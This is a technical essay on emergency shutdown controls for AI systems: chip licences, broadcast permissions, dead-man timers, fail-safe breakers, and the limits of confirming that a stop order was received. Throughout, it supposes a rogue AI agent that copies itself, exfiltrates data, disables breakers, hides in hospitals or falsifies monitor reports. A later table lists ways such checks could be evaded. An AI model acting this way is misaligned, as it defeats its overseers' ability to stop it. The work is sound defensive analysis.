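For AI chips, the permission is an offline licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware. It works as follows:

1. A regulator writes a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key.
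2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has the manufacturer's signature and isn't an older version without the licence check.
3. The chip looks for a stored licence. It checks the regulator's signature, compares the identity number with its own, and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. If the licence passes, the chip records its number in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and adds the allowance to a meter.
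5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute and displays a request for more.

The identity number stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number stops the owner from using it twice. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in 7.7 days.

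The memory in step 4 limits how many licences a chip can use. Ordinary flash memory is unsafe because an owner could restore an earlier copy and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests eFuses, which a chip can blow but never restore. However, an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, 100 fuses would last 100 days with daily licences or just over eight years with monthly ones. The proposed remedy is to issue larger licences less often. This is a serious drawback for an emergency control, because a chip with a new monthly licence could run for another month after the regulator decided to stop it.

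Measuring cycles means that the chip doesn't need to know the date, but an owner could stockpile licences and run on them after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes making each chip prove that it has used its old licences before it gets more, which requires a return path. An expiry date would solve the problem without a return path, but the chip would then need a clock that the owner can't stop or set back.

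### Where the proposal stands

In 2024 Petrie estimated that existing chips could support the firmware version within a year, but no manufacturer appears to have adopted it. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing AI chips as nascent, though they mention a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. An AI licence would need much stronger protection than Intel's system, because defeating it could bring a military or commercial advantage rather than just save a customer some money.

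Petrie's 2025 design therefore puts thousands of small "security blocks" in each new chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls an essential operation, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100 chip's area.

These chips don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies hardware off-switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes. It cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative because many states wouldn't accept another government having the power to turn off their chips.

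China's cyber regulator has already met Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could track their location and "remotely shut down the technology", according to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no such features and shouldn't have them. It argued that a kill switch would help hackers and be a permanent flaw outside the user's control. The company compared it to a parking brake that a car dealer could apply by remote control.

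Hacking is a weaker objection to licences than to a switch that obeys an "off" command, because someone who stole the licence key could only keep chips running. But licences create a single point of failure. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. An attacker could also block delivery of the licences.

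American legislation has avoided the issue so far. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* presents the bill as a ban on kill switches, but the sentence it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring one. In November 2026 the bill was one of three under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the same article, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement the tracking. Nvidia hadn't confirmed this, and licensing a chip's use would require much more than locating it.

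### Delivering licences by broadcast

A broadcast could deliver licences of the 2024 type, since the chip only has to receive a file and check it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes delivery either digitally or on physical media, and radio can carry digital files. Petrie's main 2025 design wouldn't work over a one-way broadcast because the regulator has to sign a random number generated by each security block, which means every chip must first send out about 10 kilobytes. An AI system in an isolated data centre might use this transmission to smuggle data out. Petrie also sketches a variant that replaces the random number with a counter. The regulator could predict the counter's value and broadcast a licence without a request, provided that a chip could miss one licence and still accept the next.

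Sending each receiver a separate licence would overload a slow channel. At 80 bytes each, licences for 10,000 receivers take 8.9 hours to send by longwave at 200 bits per second. A satellite television channel could send them in a fifth of a second. On longwave, the sender would do better to broadcast one signed message with a list of 10,000 bits, one for each receiver, where 1 means "run" and 0 means "let your permission expire". The list takes 50 seconds to send, and the rest of the message about three more. The sender could then stop one site without affecting the others.

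These broadcast permissions would need expiry dates, because anyone can record them. Suppose a receiver had no clock and granted 24 hours of operation for each permission with a higher number than the last. An operator could disconnect the antenna, record four permissions a day, and feed the receiver only the oldest unused one each day. After 30 days the operator would have 90 left, enough to run for three months after the broadcasts ended. With a secure clock, the receiver would reject the recordings after a day. The clock needn't be precise, since an ordinary crystal would be only about ten minutes off after a year, but it has to resist tampering and keep running when the building loses power.

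Putting the timer in the receiver that operates the site's breakers or network switches would probably be easier than putting it in every chip. The receiver could have as much secure memory as it needed and would work with old servers. But the operator could bypass it more easily than a timer in the chips, so it would suit a cooperative or regularly inspected site better than smuggled chips.

Permissions can travel by other routes as well as radio. The sender could use the internet on ordinary days, broadcast the same permissions as a backup, and send them on a memory stick to a site that had lost both. Adding routes doesn't weaken the sender's control, because withholding the signature stops delivery on all of them. Petrie's suggestions for a network failure include satellite links, carrying storage devices by hand, and making licences last for days to leave time to restore communication.

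### Choosing how long a permission lasts

Suppose 10,000 receivers depend on radio alone. The sender broadcasts a permission every six hours, and each permission lasts 24 hours (plus a few minutes, so that the fourth renewal arrives in time). Each receiver has a 90 percent chance of hearing any one broadcast, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all four broadcasts in a 24-hour window is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, so about one receiver per window stops even though the sender is still broadcasting permission.

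The windows overlap, and a new one ends every six hours. On average, one receiver is off at any moment, but about 3.6 stop each day because most hear the next broadcast and restart within six hours. If the sender stops issuing permissions because of an emergency, a receiver that has just heard one may let its AI system run for another 24 hours.

If a permission lasts *n* broadcast intervals, an average of 10,000 × 0.1ⁿ receivers are off at any time, and 36,000 × 0.1ⁿ new stoppages occur each day.

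| Length of permission | Misses in a row before stopping | Receivers wrongly off, on average | New wrongful stoppages | Longest run after permissions cease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 | 1,000 | 3,600 a day | 6 hours |
| 12 hours | 2 | 100 | 360 a day | 12 hours |
| 18 hours | 3 | 10 | 36 a day | 18 hours |
| 24 hours | 4 | 1 | 3.6 a day | 24 hours |
| 48 hours | 8 | 0.0001 | One every 7.6 years | 48 hours |

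Extending a permission by six hours makes wrongful stoppages ten times rarer but lets a dangerous system run six hours longer. With hourly broadcasts, a six-hour permission would allow six attempts, and the average number of receivers wrongly off would fall from 1,000 to 0.01. If permissions were sent on both longwave and satellite, and receivers had an independent 90 percent chance of hearing each one on each band, a 12-hour permission would be as reliable as a 24-hour permission on one band.

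In practice, misses often share a cause. A broken antenna, for example, misses every broadcast until somebody repairs it. If each antenna breaks once in ten years on average, 10,000 antennas produce 2.7 breakdowns a day, nearly as many as the stoppages that random misses cause with a 24-hour permission. A longer permission doesn't by itself prevent stoppages from broken antennas, but it gives staff time to make repairs if the receiver sounds an alarm. With a 48-hour permission and an alarm after four misses, staff would have a full day for repairs, and random misses would cause a false alarm at a given site only about once in 7.6 years.

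A long transmitter failure or a determined jammer would stop the whole fleet, whatever the odds for one receiver. The permission therefore has to last longer than the longest interruption the sender expects to have to fix. For radio alone, 48 hours seems a more sensible minimum than 24, but the jamming of V32 suggests that even 48 could be too short without a second band.

Two days is far too long to wait if an AI agent is copying itself to new machines, so the sender should also have a stop order. Receivers that get the order stop their systems within seconds, and the timers later stop the systems whose receivers missed it. Restarting after a stop order requires a manual reset on site. After a permission lapses, however, the system could restart automatically when a new one arrives, because the sender controls when permissions resume. If lapses also required a manual reset, technicians would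 have to visit three or four healthy sites a day with a 24-hour permission.

### An Electron rocket and San Francisco's robotaxis

On 25 May 2017, Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket. Four minutes into the flight, when the rocket was at an altitude of 224 km, a contractor's ground equipment lost contact with it. Rocket Lab said in a statement published by SpaceNews that the contractor hadn't enabled forward error correction, the extra data that lets a receiver repair a damaged message. The position data arrived corrupted, and the rocket disappeared from the safety officer's screen. The officer followed procedure and sent the command to shut down the second-stage engine, according to Spaceflight Now's *Rocket Lab finishes test flight inquiry, plans second launch later this year* (2017).

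The rocket had been on course for orbit. Rocket Lab's own equipment hadn't lost the data, and the problem disappeared when engineers replayed the recorded radio signal through a correctly configured device. The company called the cause a "data loss time out", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017).

A person ended this flight rather than an automatic timer, but the rule was the same, to stop if contact is lost for too long. The rule was reasonable because the officer couldn't be sure the rocket wasn't heading towards people. Ending the flight also sacrificed fairly little, since the test carried only an inert payload. The mistake was to treat silence on one data path as silence from the rocket when another path was still working. A stop-order receiver could avoid this mistake by accepting a permission from any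 of several independent routes and starting its countdown only when all of them had gone silent.

The robotaxis that blocked streets in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 are a less straightforward case. A power cut hit nearly a third of the city and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it's safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed and some cars waited in traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have lost their connection, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

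Local News Matters reported that more than 1,500 cars were inoperable. Waymo told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

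Waymo's cars needed permission most often during the San Francisco outage, which also made permission hardest to get. A dead-man timer would have the same weakness in a blackout. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. In an equivalent test of a permission system, the sender would withhold all permissions from one city's fleet and observe where the cars end up.

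Waymo's later change resembles a broadcast. In a regional outage, the company can now send one instruction to the whole fleet, so cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact remote staff, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The instruction presumably still travels over the mobile network, but a radio broadcast could carry it if that network failed.

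How the cars stopped also mattered. During the same outage, Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. A parked car does far less harm than one stopped in an intersection, so a vehicle whose permission is about to expire should accept no more passengers, finish its trip and park.

### Defaulting to disconnection

Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker for AI must fail safe, disconnecting the system if the breaker is compromised. Otherwise, an AI system resisting control would only have to disable the breaker. A simple fail-safe design uses a relay that needs a constant current to hold its contacts closed, with a spring that opens them when the current stops. Cutting the receiver's power or the wire to the relay would then stop the AI system.

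The argument is strong when there is evidence of tampering, such as an opened case or a failed self-test, but weaker when the only evidence is silence, because ordinary faults cause most silences. Suppose the sender deliberately withholds permissions once every 20 years, and once every two years a fault silences a particular receiver for long enough that its permission expires. Then only one in 11 expiries would be intentional. By the same reasoning as for doubtful orders, the receiver should stop the system only if ignoring a real emergency would do more than ten times as much harm as stopping without cause.

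A data centre that trains or runs powerful AI agents could plausibly meet that condition. An unnecessary stop there costs money and inconveniences customers, but a rogue agent could do far greater damage. A hospital scanner would not meet it. In its objection to kill switches, NVIDIA points out that its chips are in CT and MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems. If a scanner stopped in a blackout, patients could die, and leaving it on would do almost nothing to help a rogue AI system.

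Gruetzemacher also considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for automatically shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, because a false alarm would do too much damage. Yet he suggests that protocols may be needed for defaulting to such a shutdown if the people who control the infrastructure can't be reached to coordinate. That would amount to a dead-man timer on the power grid. A severe storm that cut communications could trigger it, and hospitals would lose mains power because nobody could tell the grid operator that no shutdown was needed.

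Most equipment has options between running normally and switching off. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. This would cripple a large AI model but might leave enough capacity for simple tasks. A hospital could let its servers lose their outside connections when a permission expires, while scanners and patient records kept working inside the building. This still satisfies Gruetzemacher's rule, because the servers disconnect from the network by default. A hospital whose records are in a distant data centre would need a local copy before anyone installed the timer.

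If hospitals were fully exempt, a rogue agent could hide in one, since some have servers powerful enough to run large models. The exemption should therefore cover particular machines, such as a scanner that runs only software signed by its manufacturer, rather than whole hospitals.

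## Why repeating a broadcast never confirms that it was received

After broadcasting a stop order, an official must decide whether to send it again, dispatch inspectors or let the network companies restore the internet. That depends on whether the order worked, which involves five separate questions.

| What the sender wants to know | What would show it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The signal reached the antenna | A reading of signal strength at the receiver | The message was too damaged to decode, or the receiver holds an old key |
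| The receiver decoded and accepted the order | A signed acknowledgement that quotes the order's sequence number | The relay has stuck, or its wire has broken |
| The cut-off device acted | A sensor on the breaker or switch itself | The servers have a second power supply on another circuit |
| The AI system stopped | Power and network readings from the servers | The operator's software has restarted the model at another site |
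| No copy is running elsewhere | A search of every machine that could hold one | The search missed a machine |

An ordinary acknowledgement covers only the first two rows of the table. The receiver sends it after checking the order's signature, possibly before the relay has moved. The receiver could instead wait for a sensor on the breaker, much as a rocket reports whether a command has produced an output, but that needs more wiring and gives the acknowledgement more ways to fail. If the breakers fail at one site in 200, and the AI system keeps running at one in 200 of the sites where they open, then about 100 of every 10,000 sites that acknowledge the order would still have a running system. No acknowledgement can cover the last row, because a site can report only on its own machines.

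A stopped system doesn't prove that the order arrived. A blackout may have cut its power instead. In that case, no receiver has locked the system off, and it could start again when the power returns.

### The two generals

The two generals problem, also called the coordinated attack problem, is a standard computer science puzzle about confirmation over an unreliable link. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, who may get lost or captured, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

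General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals never reach a point where both can safely attack.

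The proof works by counting delivered messages. If none arrive, B never hears of the plan, so there can be no joint attack. Now suppose that *k* messages are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must then attack too. This means *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

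Halpern and Moses explain the result through an exact definition of knowledge. Someone knows a fact if it is true in every possible course of events that fits what that person has seen so far. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They prove that:

1. If a procedure guarantees that the generals never attack alone, then the attack is common knowledge whenever it happens.
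2. If message delivery isn't guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without any messages.
3. Because the generals don't attack if no message arrives, a procedure that guarantees they never attack alone also guarantees that they never attack.

The definition of unguaranteed delivery has two parts. It must always be possible that no more messages will arrive, and anyone who has received nothing for a while must consider it possible that nobody else has either. The theorem allows for clocks. If everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, with or without messages.

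Even over an unreliable two-way link, A knows that B has the message once B's first acknowledgement arrives. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes how each further pair of acknowledgements adds another level of "A knows that B knows", though no number of them produces common knowledge. Halpern and Moses also show that no procedure can guarantee even that the second general will eventually attack if the first one does, but they point out that a procedure can make this highly probable if messages get through often enough.

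For most stop orders, the sender only needs to know that each data centre has the order, because a data centre can shut down without being sure that the others are doing the same. The two generals' problem returns if the sites depend on one another. An operator might agree to stop only if its competitors stop too, or two sites might each be set up to take over the other's work, so that stopping one moves the AI system to the other. A designer should avoid such conditions by making each receiver act on its own. Where timing matters, the order can name a time for all the sites to stop, but the sender has to accept a high probability, rather than certainty, that they will all do so.

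### Why a one-way sender is worse off

A one-way sender doesn't get even the first acknowledgement. By the definition above, the sender knows that a receiver got the order only if the receiver got it in every course of events that fits the sender's records. Those records contain the time of the broadcast and the transmitter's power readings but nothing from the receiver, so they would look the same if the receiver's antenna had failed the week before.

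Chandy and Misra prove a general version of this in *How Processes Learn*. If a receiver doesn't yet have some piece of information, and the sender later knows that the receiver has it, some communication must have travelled from the receiver to the sender in between, possibly through third parties. They also show that sending a message, unlike receiving one, never lets a process rule out possibilities. Ten broadcasts therefore give the sender no more certain knowledge than one about whether a particular receiver has the order, although they make it more likely that it does.

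Responses from third parties can be easy to overlook. The operator of V32 could have learned from the jamming that Iran's jammers had noticed the station, but not that any agent had received the message.

Chandy and Misra's model has no clocks, so adding them offers one way around the result. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) points out that someone with a synchronised clock can learn a fact about a distant place by looking at the time. If a channel guaranteed delivery within one second, its sender would know after one second that the message had arrived. No radio channel can guarantee that, but if the system has a working dead-man timer, the sender can infer from the time alone that the system has stopped.

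### How much each repeat adds

Repeating a broadcast gets the order to more receivers but doesn't confirm that any of them received it. Let *p* be the chance that a working receiver hears any one broadcast, and let *q* be the share of receivers that can't act on any broadcast because they are dead, disconnected or have the wrong key (for instance, because they missed a key replacement).

If the misses are independent, a working receiver hears at least one of *n* broadcasts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for repeats on several shortwave frequencies. Only a share 1 − *q* of the receivers work, so the chance that a receiver picked at random gets the order is

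(1 − *q*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

The table applies this to 10,000 receivers, with *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.02. The number of broadcasts includes the original.

| Broadcasts | Working receivers that missed every one | Receivers that can't respond | Total unreached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,940 | 200 | 3,140 |
| 2 | 882 | 200 | 1,082 |
| 3 | 265 | 200 | 465 |
| 4 | 79 | 200 | 279 |
| 5 | 24 | 200 | 224 |
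| 10 | 0.06 | 200 | 200 |

The first few repeats reach many more receivers, but from the fourth broadcast on, most of the receivers still unreached are ones that no repeat can reach. Going from five broadcasts to ten reaches only about 24 more. After ten, there is a 94 percent chance that every working receiver has the order, but the 200 AI systems without a working receiver are still running.

Repeating the broadcast can't reveal *q* either. If *q* were actually 10 percent, about 1,000 receivers would be unreached after ten broadcasts, and the sender's records would be identical. The sender can calculate that 97.8 percent of receivers should have the order after five broadcasts, but that figure comes entirely from assumptions about *p* and *q*, so the sender could calculate it before transmitting anything.

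Some working receivers are also in worse places than others, and any such difference makes the formula underestimate how many will have missed the order after several broadcasts. Suppose half of them hear 90 percent of broadcasts and the other half only 50 percent, which still averages 70 percent. After five broadcasts, about 153 working receivers would have missed the order instead of 24, nearly all of them in the worse half. In the extreme case, a jammer close to a site can reduce *p* to zero there, and the receiver will miss every broadcast until the jamming ends.

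A signed longwave order takes only about three seconds to send, so ten broadcasts take about half a minute and a sender should make them. But an official shouldn't treat the tenth broadcast as evidence that every receiver has now received the order. Switching to another band or sending someone to the site would help the receivers that missed it more than repeating the broadcast, and only a site visit would help a receiver with an old key.

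### Reception reports and QSL cards

Ordinary broadcasters have had the same problem since the 1920s, and listeners have helped by writing to them. A listener's reception report gives the date, time, frequency and listener's location, with some programme details to prove it was the right station. Many reports also rate the signal from 5 (best) to 1 (worst) on strength, interference, noise, fading and overall quality. If the report is accurate, the station may confirm it with a QSL card, usually a decorated postcard.

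A radio station learns that somebody heard it when a listener sends in a reception report. The QSL card it posts in reply informs the listener and adds nothing to what the station knows about its coverage, though fewer people would probably write in if the station sent no cards. Radio Prague gave its cards a new theme every year from 1997 to 2012, including castles and locomotives, which presumably gave collectors a reason to keep writing.

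The name "QSL card" probably adds to the confusion, because QSL means "I acknowledge receipt" in radio operators' code. When two amateurs talk by radio and then exchange cards, each card confirms that its sender heard the other person. A broadcaster hasn't heard the listener, so its card can only confirm that the listener's letter matches the station's log.

Listeners' reports are a real return path, but they are slow and depend on volunteers. HAARP, an American research facility in Alaska that studies the ionosphere, has asked listeners for reports on its shortwave experiments and sent cards in return. A letter that arrives two weeks later would be useless for an emergency stop order.

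### A numbers station that answered its mail

The best-documented replies from a numbers station came from OLX, a Czechoslovak and later Czech station that read out numbers for almost 23 hours a day. Priyom's page *S05b* attributes it to the Czech foreign intelligence office. Its call sign was officially registered and nominally belonged to the national news agency. The Interior Ministry sent QSL cards to people who wrote to a post-office box in Prague.

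AWR Wavescan's *Full data QSL Card for Spy Transmission, including Callsign* (2015) describes one of these cards. It shows a panorama of Prague, is addressed to Vassily, and confirms a reception report for 9320 kHz dated 7 December 1995. *The Numbers Racket* (Smolinski, 1998), a hobbyist's collection from shortly after the station closed, gives the same ministry address as Priyom and lists 9320 kHz among OLX's frequencies.

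This is fairly good evidence that the ministry sent some cards, but the evidence about how it handled requests is much weaker. *S05*, another hobbyist profile, says the station replied to anyone who asked, whereas AWR Wavescan reports only a few other known recipients. *Offices of the OLX Czech numbers station!* (2016) identifies a building where the staff would have dealt with the letters, but says how they did so is a mystery. None of these accounts cites a ministry document, and some may have copied from others. They also disagree about when the station closed. Priyom says it was last heard in 1996, Smolinski says it went silent during floods in August 1997, and AWR Wavescan says it closed in 1977. The 1977 date must be wrong if AWR Wavescan's own card is genuine, and is perhaps a misprint for 1997.

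Several hobbyists believe that no other numbers station has ever replied, but there are less certain cases. In 2002 a Taiwanese station, Star Star, read out an email address and a post-office box and asked listeners to write. One listener reported getting an email back. The next year, two others said they had received cards, but nobody has been able to verify this. Star Star uses a transmitter site of Voice of Han, a military broadcaster that has issued cards itself and so could plausibly have sent them. Hobbyists also list a reply from KKN44, a US State Department station that some of them suspected of sending numbers.

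Even a perfectly documented card would be little evidence that the spies had received the signal. The ministry learned from Vassily's report that the signal had reached him. An agent in another city, with a smaller antenna and more local interference, might have heard nothing that evening, or might have copied every figure but lost the pad needed to decode them.

Hobbyists could do slightly more for a stop order, because anyone with the public key can check its digital signature. A listener near a data centre could confirm that a complete and valid order was receivable in that town. This would help the sender estimate *p* but not *q*, because the listener can't tell whether the data centre's antenna cable is intact, which key its receiver holds or whether its breakers opened.

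### What can be inferred from silence

Suppose now that receivers do have some way to report, and one of them hasn't. How worried the sender should be depends on how many receivers normally report. Let *r* be the share of receivers that got the order, and *a* the share of those that report it. A receiver that didn't get the order never reports. A silent receiver therefore either got the order and failed to report, with probability *r*(1 − *a*), or never got it, with probability 1 − *r*. The chance that a silent receiver has the order is

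*r*(1 − *a*) / (*r*(1 − *a*) + 1 − *r*).

Suppose 98 percent of receivers got the order and 1 percent of those report back. The chance that a silent receiver got the order is then 0.9702/0.9902, or 97.98 percent, almost the same as the 98 percent before any reports came in. If 95 percent report back, the chance falls to 0.049/0.069, or about 71 percent. The table gives the results for 10,000 receivers, of which 200 never got the order.

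| Share of reached receivers that report | Silent receivers | Chance that a silent one has the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 9,902 | 97.98% |
| 50% | 5,100 | 96% |
| 95% | 690 | 71% |
| 99% | 298 | 33% |

Even when 95 percent of the receivers that got the order report back, most of the silent ones got it too. A silent receiver is more likely than not to have missed the order only if more than about 98 percent of reached receivers report. A 95 percent reporting rate is still useful, because it cuts the list of sites to inspect from 10,000 to 690. A 1 percent rate, which would be optimistic for volunteers writing letters, removes only 98 sites.

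At such a low rate, the sender also wouldn't detect a wrong assumption about dead receivers. If only 90 percent of receivers had the order, the sender would expect 90 reports instead of 98, a difference smaller than the random variation of about ten.

These figures assume that each receiver's failure to report is independent of the others'. In a blackout, a whole city's reports might fail together because they share a network, and no one could tell from the missing reports whether the city's receivers had received the order.

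According to *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018), silence can carry information only if a message would have come had things been different. Each receiver could therefore be set to send an alarm if an expected broadcast fails to arrive. If receivers and their return links never failed, silence would prove that every receiver had heard the broadcast. If a receiver can fail, silence means only that it heard the broadcast or that it has failed. This is a poor result for a stop order, because the sender would count failed receivers as having heard it.

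Adding receivers would help. If at most *f* devices can fail, and *f* + 1 of them would each raise an alarm unless they had accepted the order, then silence from all of them is conclusive, because at least one must be working. At a site with three receivers, of which at most two can fail, silence would therefore confirm that at least one had accepted the order. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir, and *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) describes a theorem showing that a silent choir is also necessary, at least when nothing actually fails and no chain of messages carries the news. But the proof assumes that the links from the devices to the listener are reliable, and a blackout would probably break all three links at once.

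A receiver also can't report missing a broadcast that it wasn't set up to expect. Missed-broadcast alarms work for scheduled tests and daily permissions, but not for a real stop order, which would come without warning. Sequence numbers would partly fix this, since a receiver that receives order 8 after order 6 can detect that it missed order 7, but only once order 8 arrives.

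## Estimating receipt by other means, and adding a return path

The sender of a stop order has to do without replies only during the blackout. On ordinary days, receivers can report test results over the internet and inspectors can visit, so the sender can estimate in advance how many receivers will fail. During the blackout, the sender can watch for signs that AI systems have stopped, or use a purpose-built return path. The table lists the main methods in roughly ascending order of cost.

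| Method | What the sender can learn | How an AI system or an unwilling operator could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor receivers at known sites | Whether a valid signal reached those places | Alter the monitors' reports on their way to the sender |
| Scheduled drills | Whether each receiver accepts an order and, in a full drill, whether the cut-off device acts and the AI system stops | Comply during the drill only, or file a false report |
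| Inspection of a random sample | How many receivers and cut-off devices in the whole fleet are likely to fail | Repair a site just before the visit, or show the inspector a receiver wired to a dummy rack |
| Watching power, traffic and services | Whether the AI system seems to have stopped | Go quiet for a while, or run on generators |
| A separate return path | Whether each receiver accepted the order and its cut-off device acted | Steal the key that authenticates the replies, or tamper with the sensor |

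All of these methods are limited to sites that the sender knows about, so none can rule out a copy running elsewhere.

### Monitor receivers

A monitor receiver is a stop-order receiver with a recorder in place of the breaker. The sender installs it at a site it controls, such as the roof of a police station, and the receiver logs the signal strength and whether each message had a valid signature. Fifty monitors would quickly reveal a weak transmitter, a wrongly signed message or a jammer that covers a city, but they could easily miss a small jammer next to one data centre. Estimates of receipt based on monitors would also tend to be too high, because the sender maintains the monitors, while a data centre's staff may neglect their own receiver.

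The transmitter's records are a poor substitute for confirmation of receipt. Britain tested its mobile-phone alerts on 7 September 2025. The Met Office's *UK mobile phones to sound emergency alert test on September 7* (2025) puts the number of mobile phones in the country at about 87 million. A government spokesperson said the message "was broadcast correctly" and that mobile operators had confirmed the test ran as expected, as Durbin (2025) reported for the BBC. But a BBC science reporter and some other people received a garbled message. Both accounts can be true, because an operator's records show what its masts sent, not what appeared on people's screens.

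An AI agent would struggle to fake a radio signal at fifty places, but it might alter the monitors' reports, so each monitor should sign its reports. In a blackout, someone also has to send the results by satellite phone or another route, which is manageable for fifty sites but not for 10,000.

### What the American alert tests found

The US Emergency Alert System (EAS) provides some of the best figures on drills for a broadcast order. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issues a test alert, which radio and television stations receive and retransmit. In the older "daisy chain", a few dozen primary stations broadcast the alert, and other stations pick it up off the air and pass it on. Newer equipment also fetches alerts over the internet. Stations then report their results to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting.

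| Test | Route | Stations that received the alert | Stations that retransmitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Daisy chain only | 82.5% | 79.8% |
| 2021 | Daisy chain only | 89.3% | 87.1% |
| 2023 | Daisy chain and internet | 96.6% | 93.6% |

The 2019 figures appear in Communications Daily's *2021 US EAS Test an Improvement but Has PEP Issues* (2022), and the later figures are in *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024).

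The 2021 test is the most relevant to a blackout. FEMA used only the daisy chain, to test whether the system could deliver messages without the internet, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *How Was The August 11 EAS Test?*. About one station in ten missed the alert. Radio World reported that the FCC concluded the system would still reach the vast majority of the public. That seems fair, since most people can pick up several stations. But a data centre depends on its own receiver, so the same failure rate for a stop order would leave about one site in ten running.

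The FCC thinks the internet route was the likely reason for the 7.3-percentage-point improvement in receipt in 2023. But receipt had already risen by 6.8 points between 2019 and 2021 without a change of route, so repairs and practice may account for part of the later rise. Some of the earlier failures were at the top of the chain, where 12 primary stations had problems in 2019 and seven out of 76 did in 2021. A stop order sent directly from transmitter to receiver would have fewer links that could fail.

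The latest test took place on 17 November 2026. FEMA (2026) called it successful the same day, and *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (Langan, 2026) reported no major technical issues. Neither statement could have been based on a full count of receipts, because stations had until 19 November to file a first report and have until 4 January 2027 to file the details, according to *Nationwide EAS Test Coming November 17, 2026* (Burgett, Meltzer and colleagues, 2026). FEMA also sent this alert through its internet-based system, so the results will be less useful than those of the 2021 test for judging how broadcast alerts would work in a blackout.

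Missing reports make all of these figures less reliable. The 2023 results cover 18,334 participants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Report Notes Internet Failures in Emergency Alert Test*, but Radio World reported that the FCC counted more than 25,000 in all. If none of the others had received the alert, the receipt rate would have been about 71 percent instead of 96.6. The true rate is probably much closer to 96.6 percent, since some stations that only repeat another station's programmes don't have to file. But the stations that don't file may well have a lower receipt rate than average. In 2021 fewer than half of low-power television stations filed a report, and those that did had a lower receipt rate than television stations as a whole.

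An average can also hide local failures. TV Technology's *Nationwide EAS Test Numbers Improve* reports that several US territories did significantly worse than the states in 2023. In Guam only a third of stations retransmitted the alert, and in the Northern Mariana Islands only a fifth. Outdated software accounted for 30 percent of the reported problems with receipt, and any receiver left in place for 20 years could develop the same problem.

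### Testing whether the equipment obeys

A station can report that it received an alert even if it did nothing difficult in response. Germany's *Steuerbarkeitscheck*, or controllability check, is a more demanding drill in which grid operators test whether power plants respond to remote commands. enercity Netz's *Gemeinsam für ein stabiles Netz* (2025), a notice to plant owners, announced a check of all registered generating and storage installations of at least 100 kilowatts that entered service before 1 May 2025. Some plants of that size have received their commands through EFR's one-way longwave system.

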